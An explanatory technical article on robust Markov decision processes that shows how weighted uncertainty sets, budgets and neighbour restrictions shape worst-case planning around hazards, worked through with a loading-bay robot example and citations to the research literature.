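# Weighted uncertainty sets in robust Markov decision processes for safety-sensitive planning

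## What is a robust Markov decision process?

A robust Markov decision process is a mathematical model for planning a sequence of decisions when the planner knows only roughly how likely each consequence of an action is. It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of sequential choice in operations research, control and reinforcement learning. An ordinary MDP has one table of transition probabilities, which the planner treats as true. A robust MDP has a set of plausible tables, and the planner looks for the plan with the best worst-case result across the set. A planner may allow the same amount of error toward every outcome, or may use weights to allow more toward some outcomes than others. This choice determines the shape of the set and can change the resulting plan, which matters most when a few of the outcomes are disasters.

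### States, actions and the Bellman equation

An MDP describes a system that is always in one of finitely many states. At each step a decision maker, called the agent, picks an action. The system then moves at random to a successor state, and the agent collects a reward, a number that may be negative. The probabilities of the move depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history, which is what "Markov" means here. A policy is a rule for picking actions. The simplest policies assign one action to each state, but a policy may also randomise or depend on the whole history.

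The planner usually adds up rewards over time by multiplying each reward that arrives t steps ahead by γ^t and summing the results, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), mention an interpretation dating back to the 1950s in which 1 − γ is the chance, at each step, that the process stops and yields no further reward. The value of a state, v(s), is the expected discounted reward from that state onward, and the value function lists these values for all states.

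The Bellman equation ties the values together:

v(s) = max_a Σ_s′ p̄(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

Here p̄ is the nominal model, the best single estimate of the transition probabilities out of state s under action a. The bracketed term is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of continuing from s′. The sum averages this term over the successor states, and the maximum picks the best action. Because v appears on both sides, the planner solves the equation iteratively, starting with any guess for v on the right and using the result on the left as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the unique solution. A policy that picks a maximising action in every state is optimal from every starting state and needs neither memory nor randomness.

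Take a robot that can cross a busy loading bay. Crossing leads to one of three successor states: the goal (it gets across), a neutral state (it has to turn back) or a hazard (it hits someone). The nominal model gives them probabilities p̄ = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). Let the bracket in the Bellman equation come to 10 for the goal, 5 for the neutral state and −100 for the hazard; these are the "values" of the three outcomes in what follows. The nominal value of crossing is then

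0.70 × 10 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.05 × (−100) = 7 + 1.25 − 5 = 3.25.

If the robot can also wait, for a certain value of 0, the ordinary planner tells it to cross.

### Why a slightly wrong estimate can spoil the plan

Suppose that the true chance of the hazard is 8 per cent rather than 5, and the chance of reaching the goal is three percentage points lower than estimated. Crossing is now worth 6.7 + 1.25 − 8 = −0.05, so waiting is the better choice. An error of this size is not unusual. An estimate based on 100 observed crossings, five of which ended in the hazard, has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The planner optimised correctly but chose the wrong action, because the estimated advantage of crossing was small enough for ordinary sampling error to reverse it.

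Errors also build up when the same transition recurs. With γ = 0.99, a machine that earns 1 per step and has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down for good at each step is worth about 50.3. If the chance is 2 per cent, the machine is worth about 33.6, a third less. Because values depend on the transition probabilities in a complicated, nonlinear way, Grand-Clément warns that a policy which performs well for the estimated probabilities may not do so for others, even close ones. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, name two sources of error, noisy data and a misspecified model. Optimisation makes the problem somewhat worse, since a planner who maximises over estimates tends to favour actions whose estimates happen to be too favourable.

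### The uncertainty set and the game against nature

The robust approach replaces the single estimate with an uncertainty set U, the set of transition models that the planner guards against. Many papers call it an ambiguity set. A simple way to build one is to take the estimated probabilities and admit every model in which each probability lies within some distance ε of its estimate. Write R(π, P) for the expected discounted reward of policy π when the true model is P. The robust problem is

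max_π min_{P ∈ U} R(π, P).

This problem is often described as a zero-sum game between the planner and an imagined adversary called nature. The planner commits to a policy, and nature then picks the model in U that gives that policy the lowest expected return. Nature is a device for obtaining a guarantee, and using it does not require believing that the world is hostile. The policy's true expected return is at least the max-min value if the true model lies in U, but there is no such guarantee if it lies outside U. Because the guarantee covers only the expected return, a robot that follows a robust policy may still end up in the hazard on a given run.

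With an arbitrary set U, this game can behave quite unlike an ordinary MDP. Grand-Clément gives an example with two actions and two possible models. In one model, the first action always leads to a good state and the second to a bad one; the other model reverses this. After each visit, the system returns to the start. A policy without memory can do no better than choose between the actions with equal probability every time, which reaches the good state half the time. A policy with memory can choose at random once, observe which state it reaches, and play the action that works from then on. The best policy therefore needs memory, and the simple recursion over states no longer finds it.

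### Rectangular sets and the robust Bellman equation

To get the recursion back, researchers restrict how nature's choices may depend on one another. An uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if nature's choice at one state-action pair never limits its choice at another. It is s-rectangular if nature chooses separately at each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. The name comes from geometry, where the two coordinates of a point in a rectangle can vary independently, each within its own interval.

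The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) illustrates rectangularity with a small model in which the agent has actions a and b in one state and a single action in another. If each of the three unknown probabilities may take any value between 0.1 and 0.9, the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular. If b's probability must always be twice a's, the two actions in the same state are linked and the set is only s-rectangular. If the probability in the other state must also equal a's, the two states are linked and the set is not rectangular.

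The distinction can change the agent's worst-case expected payoff. In another of their examples, action a pays 50 with probability x and 100 otherwise, while action b pays 100 with probability x and 50 otherwise. Nature may set x anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action before it sets x, it picks 0.9 against a and 0.1 against b, and the agent can expect 55 whichever action it takes. If nature must set one x for both actions without seeing which the agent took, its best choice is 0.5, and the agent can expect 75. The agent guarantees an expected 75 by tossing a fair coin between a and b, which is why optimal policies for s-rectangular sets sometimes have to randomise.

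For an sa-rectangular set (closed, so that a worst model exists) the max-min problem reduces to the robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ U(s,a)} Σ_s′ p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

U(s,a) is the part of the uncertainty set that concerns action a in state s. This equation differs from the ordinary one only in replacing the fixed estimate p̄ with a minimum over p. The worst case for a policy in state s is the minimum of a sum with one term per action. Under sa-rectangularity, each term depends on an independent part of the model, so each can be minimised separately. The planner therefore computes the worst-case value of each action and chooses the action with the largest. A policy that does this in every state is optimal and needs no memory or randomness. The right-hand side defines the robust Bellman operator, and applying it repeatedly to any initial guess for v leads to the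 solution, as in the ordinary case.

For an s-rectangular set, the minimum covers all actions in a state at once, so the planner has to optimise over probabilities of actions. A policy without memory is still optimal if the set is also convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its members. The set in the coin-toss example above is not convex because it contains two models but no mixtures of them.

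A robust Markov decision process must also specify whether nature chooses its model once or can choose again at each visit to a state. Suilen and colleagues report Iyengar's result that, for reward maximisation with an sa-rectangular set, the two versions are equivalent. The drawback of independence is that nature can choose the worst case everywhere at once, even where the errors could not occur together.

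### Where the model comes from

The idea of a robust Markov decision process predates the term, and Grand-Clément traces it to work from 1973. Zhong and Ye credit White and Eldeib (1994) with uncertainty sets defined by linear inequalities, and Givan and co-authors (1997 and 2000) with interval models, in which each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound. In their survey, Suilen and colleagues note parallel work in formal verification on Markov chains with interval probabilities. The modern theory dates from 2005, when Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui developed robust dynamic programming for sa-rectangular sets. In 2013, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem addressed the s-rectangular case and gave results on which kinds of policy suffice for which kinds of set.

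### The loading bay under a uniform budget

A common choice for U(s,a) is the L1 ball around the estimate p̄. It contains every probability distribution p whose absolute differences from the estimate, |p(s′) − p̄(s′)|, sum to at most a budget ψ over all successor states. In the crossing robot example, ψ = 0.1.

Probabilities must sum to one, so nature must take from one successor whatever it adds to another, and the sum of absolute changes counts this shift twice. A budget of 0.1 therefore lets nature move 0.05 of probability. (Zhong and Ye write the L1 radius as twice the "total-variation radius", which measures the probability moved.) To make the expected value as low as possible, nature moves the 0.05 from the successor with the highest value, the goal, to the one with the lowest, the hazard. Each unit of probability moved from goal to hazard lowers the robot's expected value by 10 − (−100)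 = 110, compared with 105 for a unit moved from the neutral state.

| Successor state | Value | Nominal probability | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 10 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Neutral | 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hazard | −100 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **Expected value** | | **3.25** | **−2.25** |

The loss is 0.05 × 110 = 5.5, which lowers the value of crossing from 3.25 to −2.25. Waiting is worth 0, so the robust planner chooses to wait. Each 0.01 of budget lowers the value of crossing by 0.55, so the robust planner switches from crossing to waiting once the budget ψ exceeds about 0.059. Below that, both the robust planner and the ordinary one choose to cross.

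In this calculation, the same budget can cause very different amounts of harm. If nature had moved its 0.05 from the goal to the neutral state, the robot would have lost only 0.25, which is 1/22 of what it loses when the probability goes to the hazard, even though both moves use a budget of exactly 0.1. Nature chooses the hazard because it has the lowest value, but the budget lets it move equally far in any direction. Equal distances are also not equally plausible, since the worst case doubles the chance of the hazard but lowers the chance of the goal by only a fourteenth. A uniform budget ignores how dangerous each successor state is, so the planner still has to decide how much error to allow for each one.

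## What do weights do to the worst case?

Under a uniform budget, nature pays the same price for every unit of probability it changes, whichever successor state the change affects. Set weights replace this single price with a separate one for each successor. Let y_i = p_i − p̄_i be the change in the probability of successor i, and give that successor a positive weight w_i. Two ways of measuring the total change are common:

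weighted L1 norm of y = Σ_i w_i |y_i|

weighted L∞ norm of y = max_i w_i |y_i|

The L1 norm adds up the prices of all the changes, while the L∞ norm counts only the most expensive one. In what follows, ‖y‖_w stands for either. The weighted uncertainty set is a ball around the nominal model, cut off where it would leave the probability distributions:

U(s,a) = { p : p is a probability distribution and ‖p − p̄‖_w ≤ ψ }

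*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021) gives every state-action pair its own weights and budget. The weights determine the shape of the uncertainty set, and the budget determines its size. The set is still sa-rectangular, so the robust Bellman equation keeps its form and only the result of its inner minimisation changes. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020) also treats an s-rectangular version, in which nature divides one budget per state among the actions.

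The weights in an uncertainty set are part of the planning problem, and changing them can change the best policy. Convergence proofs for the robust Bellman equation also use weights, but those only rescale the errors and do not change the policy.

### High weights protect, low weights expose

Take the robot at the loading bay again, with nominal probabilities (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and values (10, 5, −100) for the goal, the neutral state and the hazard. Moving an amount ε of probability from the goal to the hazard changes two probabilities, and under the weighted L1 norm nature pays for both changes:

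price = ε · (w_goal + w_hazard)

With a budget of ψ, nature can therefore move at most ψ / (w_goal + w_hazard) of probability. With ψ = 0.1 and weights of 1 on both the goal and the neutral state, the worst case depends on the hazard's weight as follows.

| Hazard weight | Probability moved to hazard | Worst-case hazard probability | Loss | Worst-case value of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 8.8 | −5.55 |
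| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5.5 | −2.25 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.2 | 1.05 |

Waiting is worth 0, so the robust planner waits in the first two cases and crosses in the third. The switch comes at a hazard weight of about 2.4.

A high weight on the hazard limits how far the worst case can move the hazard's probability from the estimate of 5 per cent, so the planner guards against only a small error in that estimate. A planner who wants the worst case to give the hazard a higher probability has to lower its weight. This is easy to get backwards, because in many other settings a high weight usually marks something as important, and choosing one would be cautious. There are arguments for both raising and lowering the hazard's weight.

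Because nature pays two weights for each transfer, the weight of the state that gives up probability matters as well. Ho and colleagues call the two states the donor and the receiver. If z_i is the value of successor i, Ho and colleagues show that moving probability from donor j to receiver i lowers the expected value by

(z_j − z_i) / (w_i + w_j)

per unit of budget. Starting from the nominal model, nature picks the pair with the largest ratio. Suppose that the planner leaves the hazard's weight at 1 and raises the goal's weight to 4. Taking probability from the goal now yields only 110/5 = 22 per unit of budget, but taking it from the neutral state yields 105/2 = 52.5. Nature switches donors and the loss hardly falls, from 5.5 to 5.25. Raising the weight of one donor does little if another donor of similar value is available at the old price. In this example there is no comparable substitute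 for the hazard as a receiver, which is why its weight has so much effect.

### Why weights need normalising

Multiplying all the weights and the budget by the same positive number leaves the set unchanged. For example, weights of (1, 1, 4) with a budget of 0.1 describe the same models as weights of (10, 10, 40) with a budget of 1. A planner could therefore fix the budget at 1 and control the size of the set through the weights alone.

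If the budget stays fixed, raising a weight can only remove models from the set. The table above therefore compares a set with smaller sets inside it, and the loss was bound to fall as the hazard's weight rose. The table shows the direction of a weight's effect, but it does not show that one shape is better than another of comparable size.

Behzadian and colleagues remove the redundancy by requiring the squares of the weights to sum to 1. For the robot, uniform weights become 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 each, and a budget of 0.0577 reproduces the original uniform set. Keeping that budget and normalising the other two weight vectors in the same way gives these results:

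| Weights before normalising (goal, neutral, hazard) | Weights after normalising | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0.25) | (0.696, 0.696, 0.174) | 7.30 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0.577, 0.577, 0.577) | 5.50 |
| (1, 1, 4) | (0.236, 0.236, 0.943) | 5.39 |

Normalising the weights removes almost all of the apparent benefit of the high hazard weight. It lowers the weights on the goal and the neutral state, which lets nature change their probabilities more. Any probability moved to the hazard must come from another state, so the lower weight on that state offsets most of the effect of the higher weight on the hazard. Nature can also now move a probability of 0.122 from the goal to the neutral state, compared with 0.05 under the uniform set, although this change matters little.

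Fixing the sum of squares is a convention that does not ensure two sets are equally likely to contain the true model. Behzadian and colleagues use it only as a stand-in while choosing the weights, then recompute the budget from data.

### What happens as the budget grows

With uniform weights the worst case has a simple pattern. The successor with the lowest value receives all the probability that nature moves, and the donors run dry in order, starting with the most valuable. Unequal weights break this pattern. One of Ho and colleagues' examples has four successors with values (2.9, 0.9, 1.5, 0), nominal probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2) and weights (1, 1, 2, 2). As the budget increases from zero, the worst case changes in four stages:

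| Budget | Transfer | Loss per unit of budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | successor 1 to successor 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | successor 2 to successor 4 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 to 1.8 | successor 3 to successor 4 | 0.375 |
| 1.8 to 2.7 | successor 2 to successor 4 | 0.30 |

Successor 4 is the worst outcome, but nature first moves probability from successor 1 to successor 2. Moving it from 1 to 4 would do more damage per unit of probability (2.9 against 2.0) but less per unit of budget, because it uses 3 units of budget per unit of probability instead of 2. At a budget of 0.4, successor 1 has no probability left. Nature then moves the same 0.2 of probability from successor 2 to successor 4. Raising successor 4 uses 2 units of budget per unit of probability, but lowering successor 2 frees 1 because successor 2 is above its nominal probability, so the net use is 1. Once successor 2 is back at its nominal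 probability, lowering it no longer frees budget, and successor 3 becomes the better source.

The first stage matters most to a safety-minded planner. If the worst outcome has a high weight and a mildly bad outcome has a low one, a small budget may go entirely toward making the mildly bad outcome more likely. The "worst case" then includes no increase in the probability of the worst outcome.

### A lower bound on the worst-case value

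The worst-case expected value also has a short lower-bound formula that shows the role of the weights. The nominal expected value is p̄ᵀz, the sum of each nominal probability times the corresponding value. Under a changed model p = p̄ + y, the expected value is p̄ᵀz + yᵀz, so the worst case is the allowed y that minimizes yᵀz.

Both p and p̄ sum to one, so the entries of y sum to zero. Subtracting the same number λ from every value therefore makes no difference:

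yᵀz = yᵀ(z − λ1)

where 1 is a vector of ones. The next ingredient is the dual norm, the largest effect obtainable from a change of size one:

‖c‖_dual = max { cᵀx : ‖x‖_w ≤ 1 }

A change of size at most ψ can have at most ψ times that effect, in either direction. Hence yᵀ(z − λ1) is at least −ψ · ‖z − λ1‖_dual. This holds for every λ, so the planner may use the λ that gives the tightest bound:

worst-case value ≥ p̄ᵀz − ψ · min_λ ‖z − λ1‖_dual

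*Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019) derives this bound differently, by dropping the requirement that probabilities be non-negative and taking the dual of the relaxed problem. In this dual, λ is the multiplier on the constraint that the probabilities sum to one.

To use the bound, the planner needs the dual of the weighted norm. For the weighted L1 norm it is the L∞ norm with inverted weights:

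‖c‖_dual = max_i |c_i| / w_i

The proof has two halves. Take any x whose weighted L1 norm is at most 1. Then

cᵀx ≤ Σ_i |c_i| |x_i| = Σ_i (|c_i| / w_i) · (w_i |x_i|) ≤ (max_i |c_i| / w_i) · Σ_i w_i |x_i| ≤ max_i |c_i| / w_i.

So the dual norm is no larger than claimed. Behzadian and colleagues give this inequality. Some x attains the bound. Let k be a successor for which |c_k| / w_k is largest, and let x be zero except at k, where it equals 1/w_k with the sign of c_k. Then the weighted L1 norm of x is w_k · (1/w_k) = 1, and cᵀx = |c_k| / w_k.

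Exchanging the sum and the maximum in the same argument shows that the dual of the weighted L∞ norm is Σ_i |c_i| / w_i. The maximising x has an entry of size 1/w_i at each successor i, with the same sign as c_i.

The contribution of successor i to the possible loss is divided by its set weight w_i, so it shrinks as the weight grows.

For the robot, the weighted L1 bound on the loss is 0.1 times the smallest achievable value of max_i |z_i − λ| / w_i. The best λ balances the goal against the hazard:

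| Hazard weight | Best λ | Goal: \|10 − λ\| / 1 | Hazard: \|−100 − λ\| / w_hazard | Bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −78 | 88 | 22 / 0.25 = 88 | 8.8 |
| 1 | −45 | 55 | 55 / 1 = 55 | 5.5 |
| 4 | −12 | 22 | 88 / 4 = 22 | 2.2 |

The neutral state gives a smaller number each time (83, 50 and 17), so it does not affect the maximum. The three bounds equal the three losses found by moving probability directly. With uniform weights, as Russel and colleagues note, the best λ is midway between the highest and lowest values, and the loss bound is half the budget times their difference.

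For a given t, some λ satisfies |z_i − λ| ≤ t·w_i for all successors exactly when the intervals from z_i − t·w_i to z_i + t·w_i share a point. Intervals on a line share a point exactly when every two of them overlap, and those of i and j overlap when t is at least |z_i − z_j| / (w_i + w_j). The smallest workable t is therefore the largest of these ratios over all pairs. This is also the rate at which nature's best first transfer lowers the expected value, which explains the agreement.

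### When the bound is exact

The derivation does not use the constraint that probabilities are nonnegative. By linear-programming duality, the bound equals the lowest value nature could reach if probabilities could be negative. The bound is exact when nature can reach that value with nonnegative probabilities, and too low otherwise.

Under the weighted L1 norm, the bound is exact as long as the best donor's nominal probability is at least ψ / (w_i + w_j), the amount the optimal transfer requires. The goal has a nominal probability of 0.70, so with uniform weights the bound is exact up to a budget of 1.4, fourteen times the budget in the example. Beyond that, nature has to take probability from the neutral state, which lowers the value slightly less per unit of budget, while the bound keeps falling at the same rate.

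The gap can appear much sooner when the most valuable successor is also rare. Suppose that 0.01 of the goal's probability goes instead to a fourth outcome worth 200, with uniform weights and a budget of 0.1 as before. The bound is computed as if nature could move 0.05 from this outcome to the hazard, which would lose 0.05 × 300 = 15. But nature can take only 0.01 from it and must take the other 0.04 from the goal, so the loss is 3 + 4.4 = 7.4. The bound overstates the loss by a factor of about two because it includes a model in which the fourth outcome has a probability of −0.04.

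The error is always pessimistic, so a guarantee based on the bound remains valid. The error matters more when the bound guides the choice of weights, and both Russel and colleagues and Behzadian and colleagues use it this way. Where the bound is loose, the weights that make it tightest may protect against models that cannot occur.

### Infinite and near-zero weights

As the hazard's weight increases, the loss in the robot's problem falls, but not to zero. Above a weight of 43, the worst case leaves the hazard's probability unchanged and moves 0.05 of probability from the goal to the neutral state, for a loss of 0.25. An infinite weight fixes the hazard's probability at 0.05, and the worst-case value of crossing is then 3.00.

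Behzadian and colleagues use infinite weights for transitions known in advance to be impossible. The nominal probability of such a transition is zero, and the infinite weight keeps it at zero in every model in the set. This is sensible for a robot that cannot pass through a wall, but it would be a serious mistake for an accident that has not happened yet. A hundred crossings without a collision are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a collision rate of nearly 3 per cent, yet an infinite weight would rule out every rate above zero. With a finite weight, nature can still assign some probability to a successor that never appeared in the data.

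At the other extreme, giving the hazard a weight of zero means that changes to its probability use none of nature's budget. Zhong and Ye allow zero weights in their definition, though the formula is then no longer strictly a norm and the inverse weight 1/w_i is undefined. The goal still has a weight of 1, so nature can move only 0.10 of probability from the goal to the hazard. This raises the hazard's probability to 0.15 and the loss to 11, twice the uniform figure. Lowering only one weight cannot increase the loss beyond this in the example. If the goal's weight were also zero, nature could move the goal's entire 0.70 to the hazard without using any budget, and the value of crossing would drop below −73.

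### Boxes: a separate limit for each successor

The weighted L∞ norm restricts nature in a different way. The largest of the products w_i |y_i| is at most ψ exactly when every one of them is, so each successor has its own interval, and no change uses up the allowance for another:

p̄_i − ψ/w_i ≤ p_i ≤ p̄_i + ψ/w_i

Zhong and Ye clip these intervals to the range from 0 to 1 and treat the weighted L∞ ball as a special case of interval uncertainty. The set is a box restricted to points whose coordinates sum to one. Raising a successor's weight from 1 to 4 makes its interval a quarter as wide, and a weight of zero widens it to the full range.

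With three successors and uniform weights the two norms produce the same sets. The three changes sum to zero, so one of them balances the other two, and the sum of their sizes is always twice the largest. An L∞ ball with budget 0.05 is therefore identical to the L1 ball with budget 0.1 in the running example. Unequal weights pull them apart:

| Hazard weight | L1 loss (ψ = 0.1) | L∞ loss (ψ = 0.05) | L∞ worst case (goal, neutral, hazard) |
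|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.8 | 10.75 | (0.65, 0.20, 0.15) |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | (0.65, 0.25, 0.10) |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.56 | (0.65, 0.2875, 0.0625) |

At a hazard weight of 0.25, the hazard's interval is wide enough for an increase of 0.2, but the goal and the neutral state can each give up only 0.05, so the hazard gains 0.10. Nature takes the full amount from both states, whereas under the L1 norm it would have had to choose between them. Reducing the hazard's weight below 0.5 has no further effect, because the intervals of the goal and the neutral state then limit the increase. At a weight of 4, nature raises the hazard to the top of its narrow interval and then moves another 0.0375 from the goal to the neutral state, because leaving that probability on the goal would not allow a larger change elsewhere.

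Because the sets differ in shape, they take different numbers of inequalities to describe. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) notes in an appendix that the unweighted L∞ ball needs only a pair of bounds per successor, whereas the L1 ball has in general exponentially many flat faces. Each face corresponds to one pattern of which probabilities rise and which fall. Adding one auxiliary variable per successor, equal to the size of the change in its probability, keeps the L1 description manageable, and this also works with weights.

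The L∞ ball has no budget shared across successors, so it lets nature move much more probability when there are many of them. With ten successors, each with a nominal probability of 0.1, and uniform weights, the L1 ball with budget 0.1 lets nature move 0.05 in total. The L∞ ball with budget 0.05 lets nature take 0.05 from each of five successors and add 0.05 to each of the other five, which moves 0.25 in total.

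## How can uncertainty be weighted toward dangerous states?

A planner who wants the worst case to concentrate on dangerous states can adjust four things: how much of the uncertainty budget a change in a dangerous successor's probability uses, the size of the budget at a dangerous current state, which successor states are possible, and the range of possible rewards. Each adjustment changes the set of models, so it can change the plan. The four require different knowledge to set, and they go wrong in different ways.

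### Low weights on dangerous successors

Let D be the set of successors that someone has labelled dangerous. The simplest hand-set rule is

w(s′) = κ if s′ is in D, and w(s′) = 1 otherwise, with 0 < κ < 1.

Nature can then move up to ψ / (1 + κ) of probability from an ordinary successor to a dangerous one. A weight means little to most people, but the formula also runs backwards. If a safety engineer thinks that the hazard's true probability could exceed its estimate by Δ, the weight that lets nature go exactly that far is

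κ = ψ/Δ − 1.

With a budget of 0.1 and an estimated collision rate of 5 per cent, guarding against a rate of 13 per cent (Δ = 0.08) requires a weight of 0.25, and guarding against 12 per cent requires about 0.43. Rates of 15 per cent and above would require a weight of zero or less, so the planner has to raise the budget instead.

A low weight has the intended effect only if the hazard already has a low value. Suppose the reward function omits collisions, so that the hazard and the goal both have a value of 10. Nature minimizes the expected value, so it now moves probability from the hazard to the neutral state. The low weight lets it move more probability, and the resulting "worst case" contains no collisions.

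### A larger budget at dangerous current states

The planner can instead keep the weights unchanged and replace the single budget ψ with a separate budget ψ(s,a) for each state and action. One hand-set rule is ψ(s,a) = ψ₀ · (1 + c · h(s)), where h(s) is a danger score between 0 and 1 and c sets how strongly the score affects the budget. Doubling the budget at the loading bay to 0.2 lets nature move 0.10 of probability to the hazard, which raises the loss from 5.5 to 11. The score has to be high in states that can lead to a disaster. If a collision ends the run, for example, a large budget in the collision state has no effect.

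Even a constant budget puts most of the pessimism next to hazards, where the successors' values differ most. In a corridor whose successors are worth 10 and 8, a budget of 0.1 lowers the value by at most 0.1, compared with 5.5 at the bay. A larger budget at the bay multiplies an already large loss.

Raising the budget for every action in a state may leave the choice between them unchanged. So far, waiting at the bay has had a guaranteed value of 0, equivalent to a budget of zero. Suppose a truck can also hit a stationary robot, and nature has the same budget of 0.1 against waiting as against crossing. Waiting is then worth −5 and crossing −2.25, so the robust planner crosses. Raising both budgets together does not reverse this choice until they reach 0.65.

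The same thing happens in a recent proposal that bases the budget on what the agent has yet to learn. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, consider an agent that does not know which of several types of environment it faces. The agent assigns each type z a probability b(z) and updates these probabilities as it observes more. Its budget is

ψ(b) = β · H(b), where H(b) = −Σ_z b(z) ln b(z).

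β is a constant that sets the agent's general caution. H is the Shannon entropy, which is zero when the agent is certain of the type and largest when all types seem equally likely. The budget therefore shrinks as the agent learns.

In their worked example, an agent has to cross a bridge to a goal worth 100. Sprinting costs 1 and succeeds if conditions are benign, but leads to a fall worth −1000 if they are adversarial. Crawling costs 20 and nominally succeeds in both cases. If α is the agent's probability that conditions are benign, and α is at least ψ, the worst-case values are

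sprint: −1001 + 1100 · (α − ψ)
crawl: 80 − 1100 · ψ

The two ψ terms cancel, so the agent starts to sprint when α exceeds 1081/1100, or about 0.983. An ordinary planner with no uncertainty set would switch at the same point. The budget lowers the agent's forecasts (at α = 0.5, crawling is worth −682 instead of 80) but changes no decisions in the example. Ganguly and Křetínský note that the threshold does not depend on β here, because both actions face the same penalty, but that it would if the actions faced different uncertainty.

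A budget that depends only on the state still affects earlier decisions, because it lowers the value of reaching that state. A robot with another route might avoid the bay, for example. Changing the robot's choice at the bay itself generally requires a budget that differs between actions. The definition that Behzadian and colleagues use allows this, and so does *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), which treats rectangular sets with a separate radius for each state and action.

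### Limits on which successors nature may reach

A simple set from robust statistics, the contamination set, gives nature a fixed share η of the probability to place wherever it likes:

U(s,a) = { (1 − η) p̄ + η q : q is any distribution over all states }

The expected value is linear in q, so nature puts the whole share on the worst state. If z(s′) is the value of moving to s′, the worst-case value is

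(1 − η) Σ_s′ p̄(s′) z(s′) + η · min_s′ z(s′),

where the minimum runs over every state in the model, however far away. Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, object that this admits impossible jumps. Their example is a grid with a cliff along one edge. State D is next to the cliff square E, and state A is several steps away. A gust of wind could plausibly push an agent from D to E, but the contamination set also lets nature move it from A to E in a single step. (They work with costs, so nature maximises in their formulas.)

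They also point out that the added term is the same in every state, and this has a stronger consequence than excessive caution. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state and action, that η is the same everywhere, and that the process never ends. The robust Bellman equation is then

v(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ(1 − η) Σ_s′ p̄(s′) v(s′) ] + γη · min_s′ v(s′).

The last term is a constant, so it shifts all values equally and doesn't change which action is best. Without it, the equation is the ordinary Bellman equation with a discount factor of γ(1 − η) instead of γ. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.05, the discount factor falls to about 0.94, and the planner's effective horizon, 1/(1 − discount factor), shrinks from 100 steps to about 17. The robust planner is therefore equivalent to an ordinary planner with a shorter horizon, and it may give less weight to a hazard far ahead.

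Hwang and Hong's remedy is to restrict q to the neighbours of the current state:

N(s) = { s′ : p̄(s′) > 0 for at least one action in s }

The minimum then runs over N(s) only. State D's value reflects the nearby cliff, while the cliff affects A's value only through the states between them. Restricting the minimum in this way is equivalent to placing infinite weight on every non-neighbour's share of q.

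N(s) is defined for each state and covers all its actions, so it has the same limitation as a budget that depends only on the state. At the loading bay, the hazard is a neighbour because crossing can lead to it, so nature can also send the planner there when it waits. With η = 0.05, crossing is worth 0.95 × 3.25 − 5 ≈ −1.91 and waiting is worth −5, so the planner crosses. If each action has its own list of successors, waiting cannot lead to the hazard, so the value of waiting stays at 0 and the planner waits. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* (2026) includes such a list for each state and action in its definition of a robust MDP.

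Hwang and Hong tested their set by training agents in one environment and evaluating them in a perturbed copy, where the agent sometimes took a random action or the physical parameters had changed. They trained five agents per method and tested each 100 times. In the cliff grid, an ordinary learner took the shortest path, along the cliff's edge. Agents trained with the neighbour-restricted set kept away from the edge, while the contamination set did not produce a robust policy.

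For continuous state spaces, where listing neighbours is impractical, they added a second, "pessimistic" agent. At each step, it starts from the main agent's state and takes the action with the worst expected outcome. The resulting state stands in for the worst neighbour. On simulated control tasks, the trained agents earned higher rewards under perturbation "for some cases". Training took 1.6 to 2.5 times as long as with the ordinary algorithm on the three tasks they timed.

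As a check, Hwang and Hong replaced the trained pessimistic agent with an untrained one that picks a neighbour at random, and performance was about the same. They take this as evidence that their set is stable even when the search for the worst neighbour goes wrong. The result also suggests that much of the gain on these tasks came from excluding distant states, or from exposure to random nearby ones, and that finding the worst neighbour added little. The experiments date from 2023 and use small benchmarks and learning algorithms from the mid-2010s, so they show that the idea can work but not how much it would help elsewhere.

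The serious risk is that the list of neighbours leaves out a real hazard. In Hwang and Hong's tabular algorithm, a state joins the list only after the agent has moved there during training. Their error bound assumes that the list includes the worst neighbour, an assumption they expect to hold with high probability. It is most likely to fail for rare disasters. A hazard with a one-in-a-thousand chance per visit has about a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in a thousand visits.

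Some uncertainty sets impose such a limit without anyone having chosen it. A common way to measure the gap between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is infinite if a model gives positive probability to an outcome with a nominal probability of zero. A KL ball therefore excludes every such model. Ganguly and Křetínský calculated the worst case for a transition with a nominal value of 57.5 and a catastrophe whose nominal probability is zero, using a radius of 0.25 for three different distances:

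| Distance | Probability moved to the catastrophe | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.00 | −3.4 |
| Total variation | 0.25 | −217.5 |
| Wasserstein | 0.40 | −345.0 |

A radius of 0.25 means something different for each distance, so the sizes of the losses are not directly comparable. But the zero in the first row would remain at any finite radius.

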